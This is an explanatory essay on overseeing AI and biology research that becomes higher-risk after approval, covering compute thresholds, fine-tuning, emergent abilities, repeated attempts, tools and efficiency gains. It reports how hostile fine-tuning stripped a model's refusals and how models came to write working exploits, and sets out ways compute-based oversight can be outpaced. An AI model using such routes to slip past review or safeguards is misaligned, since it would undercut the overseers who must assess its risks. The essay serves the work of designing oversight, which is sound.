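# Handling Research Projects That Become Higher-Risk Partway Through Supervised Development

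## What supervised development is and how projects are admitted

Supervised development allows useful but potentially dangerous research to proceed only under the continuing oversight of a body that can inspect it and stop it. Before work starts, that body makes an admission decision about whether the project may go ahead and under which conditions. Federally funded biologists in the United States have worked under rules of this kind since 2012, and several groups have now drafted similar ones for AI. The difficult projects are those that an overseer admits as low-risk but that turn out to be higher-risk weeks or months later.

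In a hypothetical case, a company asks to train a language model on 64 high-end AI chips for about nine days. The run is small by current standards, the methods are familiar and the training data is unremarkable, so the reviewers approve it as low-risk, on condition that they may test the model as it develops. A week in, a tester gives the partly trained model a piece of software that was not in its training data, and the model finds a security flaw and produces a working attack without human help. The application was honest and the company followed its plan, but it now has a model that the reviewers would have refused had they known it would be able to do this.

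The company's model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the model predicts its data better. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or modify the model. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, at intervals so that a tester can run a capability evaluation (a test of what the model can do, including harmful things) before training ends. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Nine days of training on 64 chips takes roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a 5 followed by 22 zeros. A developer can later fine-tune the finished weights, which means training them further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning usually uses a small fraction of the original run's compute.

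The invented model is also dual-use research, which has legitimate aims but results that could also cause serious harm. A model that finds security flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. The best-known examples of dual-use research come from biology, such as gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other biological agent new or stronger properties. Only some gain-of-function research is considered dangerous.

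Overseers have limited time, so they sort projects at admission into risk tiers, which set how closely they will watch each one. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, is revising its biosafety rules to match oversight to risk. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending the rules to all biohazards while removing paperwork for low-risk work. The criteria for assigning a tier differ between biology and AI.

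### Biology: judging a proposal by its expected results

In the life sciences, reviewers ask what an experiment is likely to produce. The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), issued in July, sets out the current American rules. It lists seven outcomes, including making a biological agent more harmful, helping it spread, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct one. Research is "dangerous gain-of-function research", and gets no federal money, if it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of such an outcome and could do serious damage to society. Other research that could have such an outcome may still get funding after review.

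The lead scientist on an application must first state in writing whether the proposal falls into either category. If it may, the scientist and a committee of at least five qualified members at the institution weigh the risks and benefits. If the funding agency is still interested, the scientist and committee write a full assessment and a plan for avoiding the forbidden outcomes. A single independent federal body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the applications whose lead scientists said they fell into neither category.

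All of this depends on expert forecasts, and the policy defines fairly exactly how strong they must be. An experiment "has the potential" for an outcome if people with the relevant expertise would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but outcomes that are technically possible and highly unlikely do not count. This standard leaves room for disagreement. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, warns that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language account of scientists' reactions.

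### AI: judging a training run by its size

The most detailed admission scheme for AI is in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the building of AI far beyond human ability. All four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that considers such AI likely to cause human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the treaty as one example of what an agreement might look like, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist.

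The draft sorts training runs by thresholds, fixed values above which stricter rules apply. The table's comparisons use the H100, a widely used NVIDIA AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Size of the run | Rule in the draft | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report, no approval, no monitoring | About a week on 16 H100s |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, written approval, monitoring | Up to two years on 16 H100s |
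| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | DeepSeek-V3, near the state of the art in mid-2025, took 3 × 10^24 |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | About ten weeks on 16 H100s |

Post-training means any training after a model's main run, including fine-tuning. Its limit is lower because of models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many are public. Scher and colleagues reason that no treaty could stop people from running these models, but it could stop them from making large modifications. The draft therefore counts any further training of a model older than the treaty as post-training.

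The thresholds are cautious guesses. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far looked harmless, and a hobbyist would not reach that size by accident. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, so they set the upper limit low and let the treaty's technical staff revise it. Others have proposed very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the four proposed agreements that name a figure. The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two, a thousandfold range.

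The invented company's run, at 5 × 10^22 FLOP, would fall in the monitored band. Before it began, the company's government would have to send the treaty's technical staff, the Coalition Technical Body, a report containing all the training code and data and an estimate of the total compute. The staff could read the data on site, under supervision and with a log of who looked at what. If the company held data back, the staff could refuse the run for that reason alone. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to be present at the facility and approve the run in writing. Either side could refuse or demand changes.

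The inspectors would also compare the code with a "Whitelist" of permitted training techniques. The treaty restricts research into better training methods as well as large runs, so an unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done restricted research. Training seldom goes exactly to plan, and sending every adjustment back to two governments would be unworkable, so the technical staff would approve a set of small modifications in advance. The company would only have to report each one when it made it. The draft gives no examples, but a change to how far the weights move at each step would be an obvious candidate. During the run, the staff could ask for checkpoints and order a pause if the results worried them. They could also make exceptions, even for runs above the 10^24 limit, for work they consider safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

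Existing law requires much less. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train counts as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Above 10^25 FLOP, regulators presume that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will, but does not need permission to start training.

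The position is less clear in the United States, where the government has not published its framework for reviewing AI models. Outsiders do not know which models it covers, among other things, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). A bill in Congress would go further and require permits for work on "advanced" AI, with a threshold that officials could change as the technology develops, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

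### Three ways an admitted project becomes higher-risk

Sometimes the work itself changes. For example, a team might get approval to train a general-purpose model and then, halfway through, add a long stretch of training on computer-security problems, so the project is no longer the one the reviewers assessed. The American life-science policy requires scientists to stop and report if their research changes in a way that raises the risk.

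In other cases the work stays the same and a test reveals a capability the model already had, as with the invented company. This can happen long after training ends. Scher and colleagues point out that somebody might discover a new way of prompting (wording the instructions given to a model) that makes an old model perform much better on a critical test. The Whitelist does not protect against this, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged and the draft does not count it as a training method.

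A project's risk status can also change because the rules or the outside world change while the laboratory's work stays the same. In May 2025 a presidential order told American agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. In June the NIH issued instructions for terminating or suspending such projects, a step that NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists among its antecedents. Huxiu puts the number of suspended projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, which critics of the suspensions describe as slow to spread and treatable. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), earlier frameworks centred on a limited list of regulated pathogens, while the 2026 policy focuses on the possible consequences of the research. A scientist whose microbe was never on the list can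 therefore now need a review even if the experiments have not changed.

These cases differ in who finds out first. A team knows when it has changed its own plan, so a duty to report may be enough if the team is honest. Nobody knows about a hidden ability until somebody tests for it, so even an honest team can miss it. When the rules change, the regulator knows and has to work out which existing projects are affected.

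### Why admission cannot settle the matter

Reviewers can't tell from an application what a model will be able to do, so a better admission process could do only so much to catch projects that later become higher-risk. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit training by the resulting system's abilities, but that they use compute instead because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training.

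Developers do predict one quantity well, a model's error in predicting text. This error falls along a smooth curve as models grow and train on more data, so a few small runs are enough to estimate it for a large model. Developers hope that abilities follow the error. In the best case, a model's score on a task, *y*, fits the formula *y = a · exp(c · x) + b*, where *x* is its prediction error on text held back from training and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants estimated from small models. An overseer could then calculate a large model's score before anyone trained it.

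Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works by re-examining 46 standard language tasks from an earlier study. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or rose abruptly. An abrupt rise is the worst of these for an overseer because tests on small models give no warning of it. The curves could also differ between experimental set-ups. On one common-sense quiz, one research group's results followed a clean curve while another's went up and down, though both groups had trained models on some of the same data. Their set-ups differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

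The 39% comes from ordinary benchmarks, so it should not be treated as a measured failure rate for dangerous abilities. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may make forecasts more reliable, and researchers are working on such methods. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), one of the newer attempts, notes that earlier approaches had not been tested on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming, which are presumably closer to the abilities an overseer would worry about.

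*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews a result that models with the same prediction error have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, even if they differ in size and design. An overseer who had already tested one model could therefore guess a good deal about another that matched it in both data and error. This helps less when a project brings new data. Post-training also makes abilities harder to predict, because it often draws out abilities that were latent in the weights. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work showing that models with similar training compute vary widely as a result, so two projects in the same compute tier could have very different abilities.

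Biologists have a better basis for their forecasts, but their standard deliberately excludes outcomes that experts consider highly unlikely, so it allows some surprises. The policy doesn't say what probability counts as "highly unlikely." If it meant a 1% chance and reviewers admitted 200 such experiments, they should expect about two to produce the unlikely outcome, even if every forecast was accurate.

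## How fine-tuning, scaling and longer running times raise a project's risk

A developer can make a model more capable after approval by fine-tuning it, training it for longer or at a larger size, letting it do more computation on each problem, or connecting it to other software. Extra computation per problem and new software connections don't change the weights the overseer tested. Larger training runs are expensive and fairly easy to see, while one engineer can sometimes make the other changes in an afternoon.

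### Fine-tuning

A little further training can improve a model's score on a particular task as much as a far larger original training run would have. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures this improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain". This is the training compute an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced model's score, divided by the compute used to train the enhanced model before its enhancement. A gain of 5 means that the enhanced model does as well on that test as an unenhanced model with five times the training compute.

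Most of the enhancements surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. In one case, researchers taught a fairly small model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, using about 0.1% of the compute of its original training. It then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates.

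For the invented company in the previous section, fine-tuning with 1% of the original run's compute would take about two hours on the same 64 chips. A 20-fold gain would make its model perform as well on some task as one trained with 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which the draft treaty's ban begins. The fine-tuning would use only 0.5% of the compute that the treaty allows for post-training.

That calculation overstates the usual effect of fine-tuning, because the gains tend to be narrow. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction-following and none on many other language tests. But a narrow gain is little reassurance to an overseer who is worried about one dangerous skill. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and have little confidence in any single estimate.

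In 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous a hostile user could make the model, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) examined how the model compared with those already available and how much further training could add. They trained private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

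They compared these versions with three open-weight Chinese models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) and with OpenAI's own o3, whose weights are private. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its label for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, for example, a High model could give novices meaningful help creating known threats.

Fine-tuning helped a lot in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing questions, but the biology version beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by one point. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3. In cybersecurity the gains were within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on simulated networks unless it had hints. Most failures came from problems such as managing time badly or dropping promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.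 Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that specialised training added little, because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively for general work of this kind.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach High, and the company released the model. METR (2025), an independent evaluator that reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI's assessment also did not consider anyone with more resources than its imagined attacker. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then releases the weights. An overseer could easily have accepted such a project as low-risk.

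The study is good evidence about one model in the middle of 2025, but the models available for fine-tuning have improved much since. By July 2026 OpenAI was treating all three of its new models, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation that put the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and cybersecurity tasks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats testing under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before any release of weights, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a modified model could do.

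OpenAI now sells a specialised security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that the company tested it separately before launch and rated it High, one level below Critical. The Next Web notes that it is better than the general model at the narrow offensive task but worse at finding flaws and writing reports. An overseer who looked only at average scores could therefore miss an increase in the offensive skill that matters for risk.

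### Why a skill can appear abruptly as training grows

A model's prediction error is an average over a huge number of guesses about all kinds of text, so a sudden improvement in one skill barely changes it. An overseer can therefore see the error fall smoothly while the model goes from almost no ability at a particular task to competence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews a well-known example, three-digit addition, in which a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

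In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most such jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests.

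Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only if all *L* digits are right. If errors are independent, the model's expected score is *p^L*. For a five-digit answer, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the score from 3% to 33%, and raising *p* to 0.95 brings it to 77%. As the model steadily improves at each digit, its score can stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply.

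Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed jumps in ability in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When they gave partial credit on arithmetic, scores rose smoothly with model size. They also wrote more test questions and found that small models that had seemed unable to do the sums got some of them right.

Berti and colleagues are not persuaded, partly because partial credit can treat a large error as a small one. If the right answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also cite experiments in which jumps remained under smoother scoring. In one, Du and colleagues tested three models repeatedly during training. On several tasks, the models stayed near chance until their prediction error fell below a particular value, and then improved quickly. A jump like this could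 happen in the middle of a single approved run.

In another experiment from the review, Gu and colleagues added a small set of fact-filled biographies to a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the data, the model memorised essentially none of their facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times, but above that share memorisation rose rapidly. This suggests that a team could change what its model learns quite sharply with an adjustment to its data that might look too minor to report.

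Sun and Wang, by contrast, pooled results from thousands of models and found no sharp jump on any of twelve standard tests. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. Training involves chance, starting with the random initial values of the weights. The researchers trained many small models that differed only in this randomness. Near the point where a skill emerged, the models split into those that had learned it and those that had not. As models grew, the share that succeeded rose smoothly, but performance could still seem to jump when judged from single runs. If large models behave the same way, an overseer who has tested one run cannot assume that a repeat with the same code and data would be equally harmless.

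For an overseer, the dispute is mainly about how much warning to expect. Real attacks are often all-or-nothing, because an attack that needs five steps fails if only four work. Harm could therefore arrive suddenly even if Schaeffer and colleagues are entirely right. Their argument implies that testers should score each step separately, since progress on the steps would show up while complete attacks were still failing. Experiments by Du, Gu and Zhao suggest that this will not always work. Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary language tasks or small models, so it is unknown how often step-by-step scoring would fail for dangerous skills.

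### Dangerous abilities that nobody trained for

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers also use "emergent" for abilities that a developer never explicitly trained a model to have. Such an ability may grow gradually, but it can still surprise an overseer who judged the project by its stated purpose.

The clearest case so far comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) described a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. The researchers gave it flaws that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser and asked it to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Only a month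 earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack software. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing software. If they are right, reviewers would have had to object to making the model a better programmer, because searching the training plan for hacking lessons would not have revealed the problem.

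Anthropic had commercial reasons to present Mythos Preview as exceptional, but outside evidence supports much of its account. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and found it a step up from its predecessors. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend (with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months), mostly because of its exploit-writing. The evidence that it is better at finding flaws is weaker. Companies reported many more flaws after the model appeared, but they were also spending much more on looking for them. In curl, which is heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

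The model seems to have stood out because it could complete every step of an attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say they were most concerned by its ability to turn flaws into the components of an exploit and then join these into complete attacks. The arithmetic of *p^L* would predict a steep rise in this ability, although two models are too few to tell whether this explains the result.

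In Epoch AI's comparison, an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was about as good at security tasks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Reviewers who had tested only the early checkpoint would have underestimated the finished model, even with accurate results.

OpenAI had a similar experience that summer with Astra, then unreleased. After a few days of internal tests, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. About three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model to do so.

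### Longer running times and tools

A finished model can do better if it uses more computation on each problem. Language models write their answers in small pieces called tokens, doing a fixed amount of work for each, so a model that writes out its intermediate steps does more work before it answers. Davidson and colleagues estimated that, on many tests, this alone improved performance as much as increasing the training compute more than ninefold. It needed no further training but made each answer about ten times as expensive.

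A user can also have the model try repeatedly. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise, as when a program breaks into a system, and less when somebody has to pick the right answer out of many. When Wallace and colleagues had their model answer biology questions many times and took the most common answer, its scores did not improve.

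Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level hacking contests. They thought this many attempts might be practical for an attacker studying public code in private, but would deter one trying to stay hidden on someone else's network.

Repeated attempts have become affordable for many organisations. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on one operating system for under $20,000, which produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Newer models may also need less computation for the same result. OpenAI reports that Astra did much better than its predecessor on a set of recent browser flaws while generating far fewer tokens.

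Tools change what a model can do by supplying information or letting it act. A developer might connect a model to a web browser, or set up several copies as an agent that divides a task among them and checks the results. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from one such agent at more than 10 on a programming test, at about 80 times the usual running cost. AISI saw Mythos Preview carry out multi-stage attacks after giving it network access and explicit instructions to attack.

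Tools can also undo a precaution taken during training. Some developers remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained this way answered questions about biological threats effectively once O'Brien and colleagues gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers. It is less certain whether the model could do the same on complex real-world tasks, because finding and using the right sources takes some expertise.

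An approval based on tests of the weights can therefore go out of date while the weights stay the same. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", applying protective measures at a capability level somewhat below the one considered dangerous. The buffer has to cover enhancements that nobody has invented yet, and their estimates range too widely, from about 5 to several thousand, to be much help in choosing its size.

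### Cost, speed and visibility

Large training runs leave plenty of evidence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power, for billing. Software can use signals like these to identify AI training with 95% accuracy, at least when customers aren't trying to hide it. But each company's records cover only its own machines, not computers that a developer owns.

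A two-hour fine-tuning job would be much harder to detect. An overseer would probably need access to the project's own logs, which should show the new data and the new weights. Changes in running time or tools produce no new weights, so the evidence is in records of how people use the model. Even developers have not always closely monitored how their models are used. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used to monitor only the training and internal uses it considered riskiest. After the Astra results, it began monitoring every use of that model with tools. It estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored.

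| Route | Added cost | How soon ability can change | What an overseer could see | Does a count of original training compute include it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Usually under 1% of original training compute | Hours or days for a small job | New data and weights in the project's logs | No |
| Longer or larger training run | Grows with the size of the run | Days to months, possibly with abrupt gains | Chip use, power use, bills | Yes |
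| More computation per problem | From about 10 to 200 times the usual running cost in Davidson and colleagues' costlier examples | At once | Usage records; weights unchanged | No |
| Tools and agents | Little or no training; sometimes much higher running costs | As soon as the software works | New connections and permissions; weights often unchanged | No |

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the main compute thresholds in law and policy don't cover computation after training. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a hundredfold difference could move a model from well above the EU's 10^25 threshold to well below it.

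Developers can also combine these routes. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned technical text gave a gain of more than 67 on mathematics tests. When the researchers also had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, the gain on two of these tests rose above 2,000. The invented company could fine-tune its model for two hours, connect it to a browser and run it a thousand times on the same piece of software, and its original training run would still count as 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

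## Why efficiency gains make fixed compute thresholds out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP permits more capable models each year. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data. A team could get approval for a training run below the limit, do a second run of the same size a year later, and produce a model that, at the time of approval, would have needed more compute than the limit allows.

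Alibaba's Qwen models show how quickly this can happen. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, compares two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored better and took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about a tenth as much as the older one. That put it below the threshold for the draft treaty's ban, while the older model was well above it. Part of the improvement came from letting the newer model reason at length, which made it more expensive to run. But even before post-training, the two models performed very similarly.

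Effective compute puts such runs on the same scale. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If new methods need a third of the compute that old ones did, a run of 10^23 FLOP with the new methods has an effective compute of 3 × 10^23 FLOP relative to the old ones. Like a price adjusted for inflation, the figure means little without a base date. The sensible base date for an overseer is the day of admission, because that is when somebody last decided how much compute was acceptable.

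### How fast the compute requirement falls

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by about two-thirds each year. This figure covers only pre-training, a model's main training run, so it leaves out most of the techniques that have improved models since. It also assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. In the Epoch AI essay, a researcher who worked on the 2024 study concedes that this assumption is clearly false and that correcting for it could make the estimated growth in efficiency as much as nine times slower.

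Scher used a simpler method on newer models, from 2023 to 2025. He chose a series of ability levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them to see how fast the compute requirement was falling. The median line gave a 16-fold reduction per year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most gave nearly 60-fold, which means the requirement halved every two months.

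Some of the lines rested on only two or three models, and the yearly reductions ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. A critic who replied to the post argued that two inefficient early models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. Scher removed both and still found a median reduction of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections remained, including that newer developers may train specifically for the benchmarks and that newer models often do more computation per answer, which isn't included in training compute. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low. For one level of ability, the critic forecast a reduction of about 13-fold over the year from September 2025, and Scher forecast 20-fold. Scher's 80% range for the general rate runs from 2-fold to 200-fold.

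Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly other developers can reach an existing ability with less compute. Researchers forecasting the best models measure how much the frontier advances through better methods. Catch-up can be faster because a developer catching up already knows the ability is possible and can often train on the leading model's output. It is also the more relevant rate for a supervised project that starts below a threshold, since the project will usually be reproducing, with less compute, something a larger developer has already done.

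Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to overcome the shortage of data by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Benchmarks quickly become too easy to separate the best models, and a common scale allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. To estimate progress from this scale, they needed to know how much extra compute improves ability when methods stay the same. As Scher points out, their main estimate of that effect came from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. Epoch AI puts their central result at sixfold a year, with a range from 2-fold to 50-fold depending on the model family.

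In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where the gains came from by removing improvements from a small modern model one at a time. Most made less than a twofold difference, and together they made less than a tenfold difference, far less than the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. The researchers also compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, it was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

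Extrapolating these results to the much larger runs of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, much of the measured progress came from applying more compute to a few good ideas, and small projects gained much less than large ones. The extrapolation is long, though, since the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test improvements in data or post-training.

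Epoch AI suspects that better data explains a good deal of the rest. One technique is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance for 3% of its training compute. The usual way of counting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so the whole saving looks like an efficiency gain. Distillation also means that a supervised project could become more capable when another company releases a strong model, even if nobody on the project has a new idea.

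Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the efficiency of one series of modern models grows by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but does not grow when compared with ordinary transformers. A project that already used the best methods at admission may therefore have less to gain than the historical averages suggest.

Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting all kinds of training, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold, citing a 2024 study. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives 3-fold to 60-fold. The ends of Barnett's range measure different things, so it isn't the uncertainty around one number. The lower end matches the pre-training estimate for 2012 to 2023, and the upper end is Scher's weighted average for catch-up between 2023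 and 2025, with post-training included. Both could be roughly right.

### A worked example

Suppose reviewers admit a project to train a model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the draft treaty's 10^24 limit. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, a run of *C* FLOP that uses the best methods available *t* years after admission has an effective compute of

*E = C × g^t*

in admission-date terms. The project needs a fivefold gain to match a 10^24 run, so *t* = ln 5 / ln *g*. At threefold a year this takes about 18 months, and at 60-fold about five.

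| Estimate | Method | Yearly reduction in compute | Time for 2 × 10^23 FLOP to match 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 26 months |
| Ho and Besiroglu's 2024 study | Statistical model, pre-training only | 3-fold | 18 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Common scale for 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 11 months |
| Epoch AI | Best guess from the literature | 10-fold | 8 months |
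| Scher, median | Cheapest models at each ability level | 16-fold | 7 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Same | About 60-fold | 5 months |

Efficiency gains made elsewhere do not help a training run that is already under way unless the team changes its methods, because the run still uses the code and data the reviewers approved. Even if the invented company from the first section had adopted every new technique the day it appeared, nine days of progress at the 60-fold rate would have added only about 11%.

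The problem arises when a team repeats or changes its work. A laboratory might ask to renew an approval on the same terms, and the reviewers might agree because the compute figure hasn't changed. The laboratory might also repeat a run with the current version of its software to check a result, or replace part of its training data with text from a newly released model during a long run. The draft treaty's list of permitted techniques and its rules on reporting changes should catch some of this, but a scheme that only counted operations would record the same 2 × 10^23 FLOP each time.

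An overseer could use the formula to decide how often to review a project. In this example, an annual review would come in time if the true rate were threefold. If it were 60-fold, the review would come about seven months after the project had passed the equivalent of the limit.

The formula shouldn't be pushed much further than that. The European Union published its AI Act, with its 10^25 FLOP threshold, in July 2024. If efficiency improves threefold a year, about 7 × 10^23 FLOP would give the same capability in December 2026 as 10^25 FLOP did then. If it improves 60-fold a year, 5 × 10^20 FLOP would be enough, and 16 H100s could do that in roughly eight hours, which is very hard to believe. The highest rates probably describe short periods of rapid catch-up, often starting from inefficient models.

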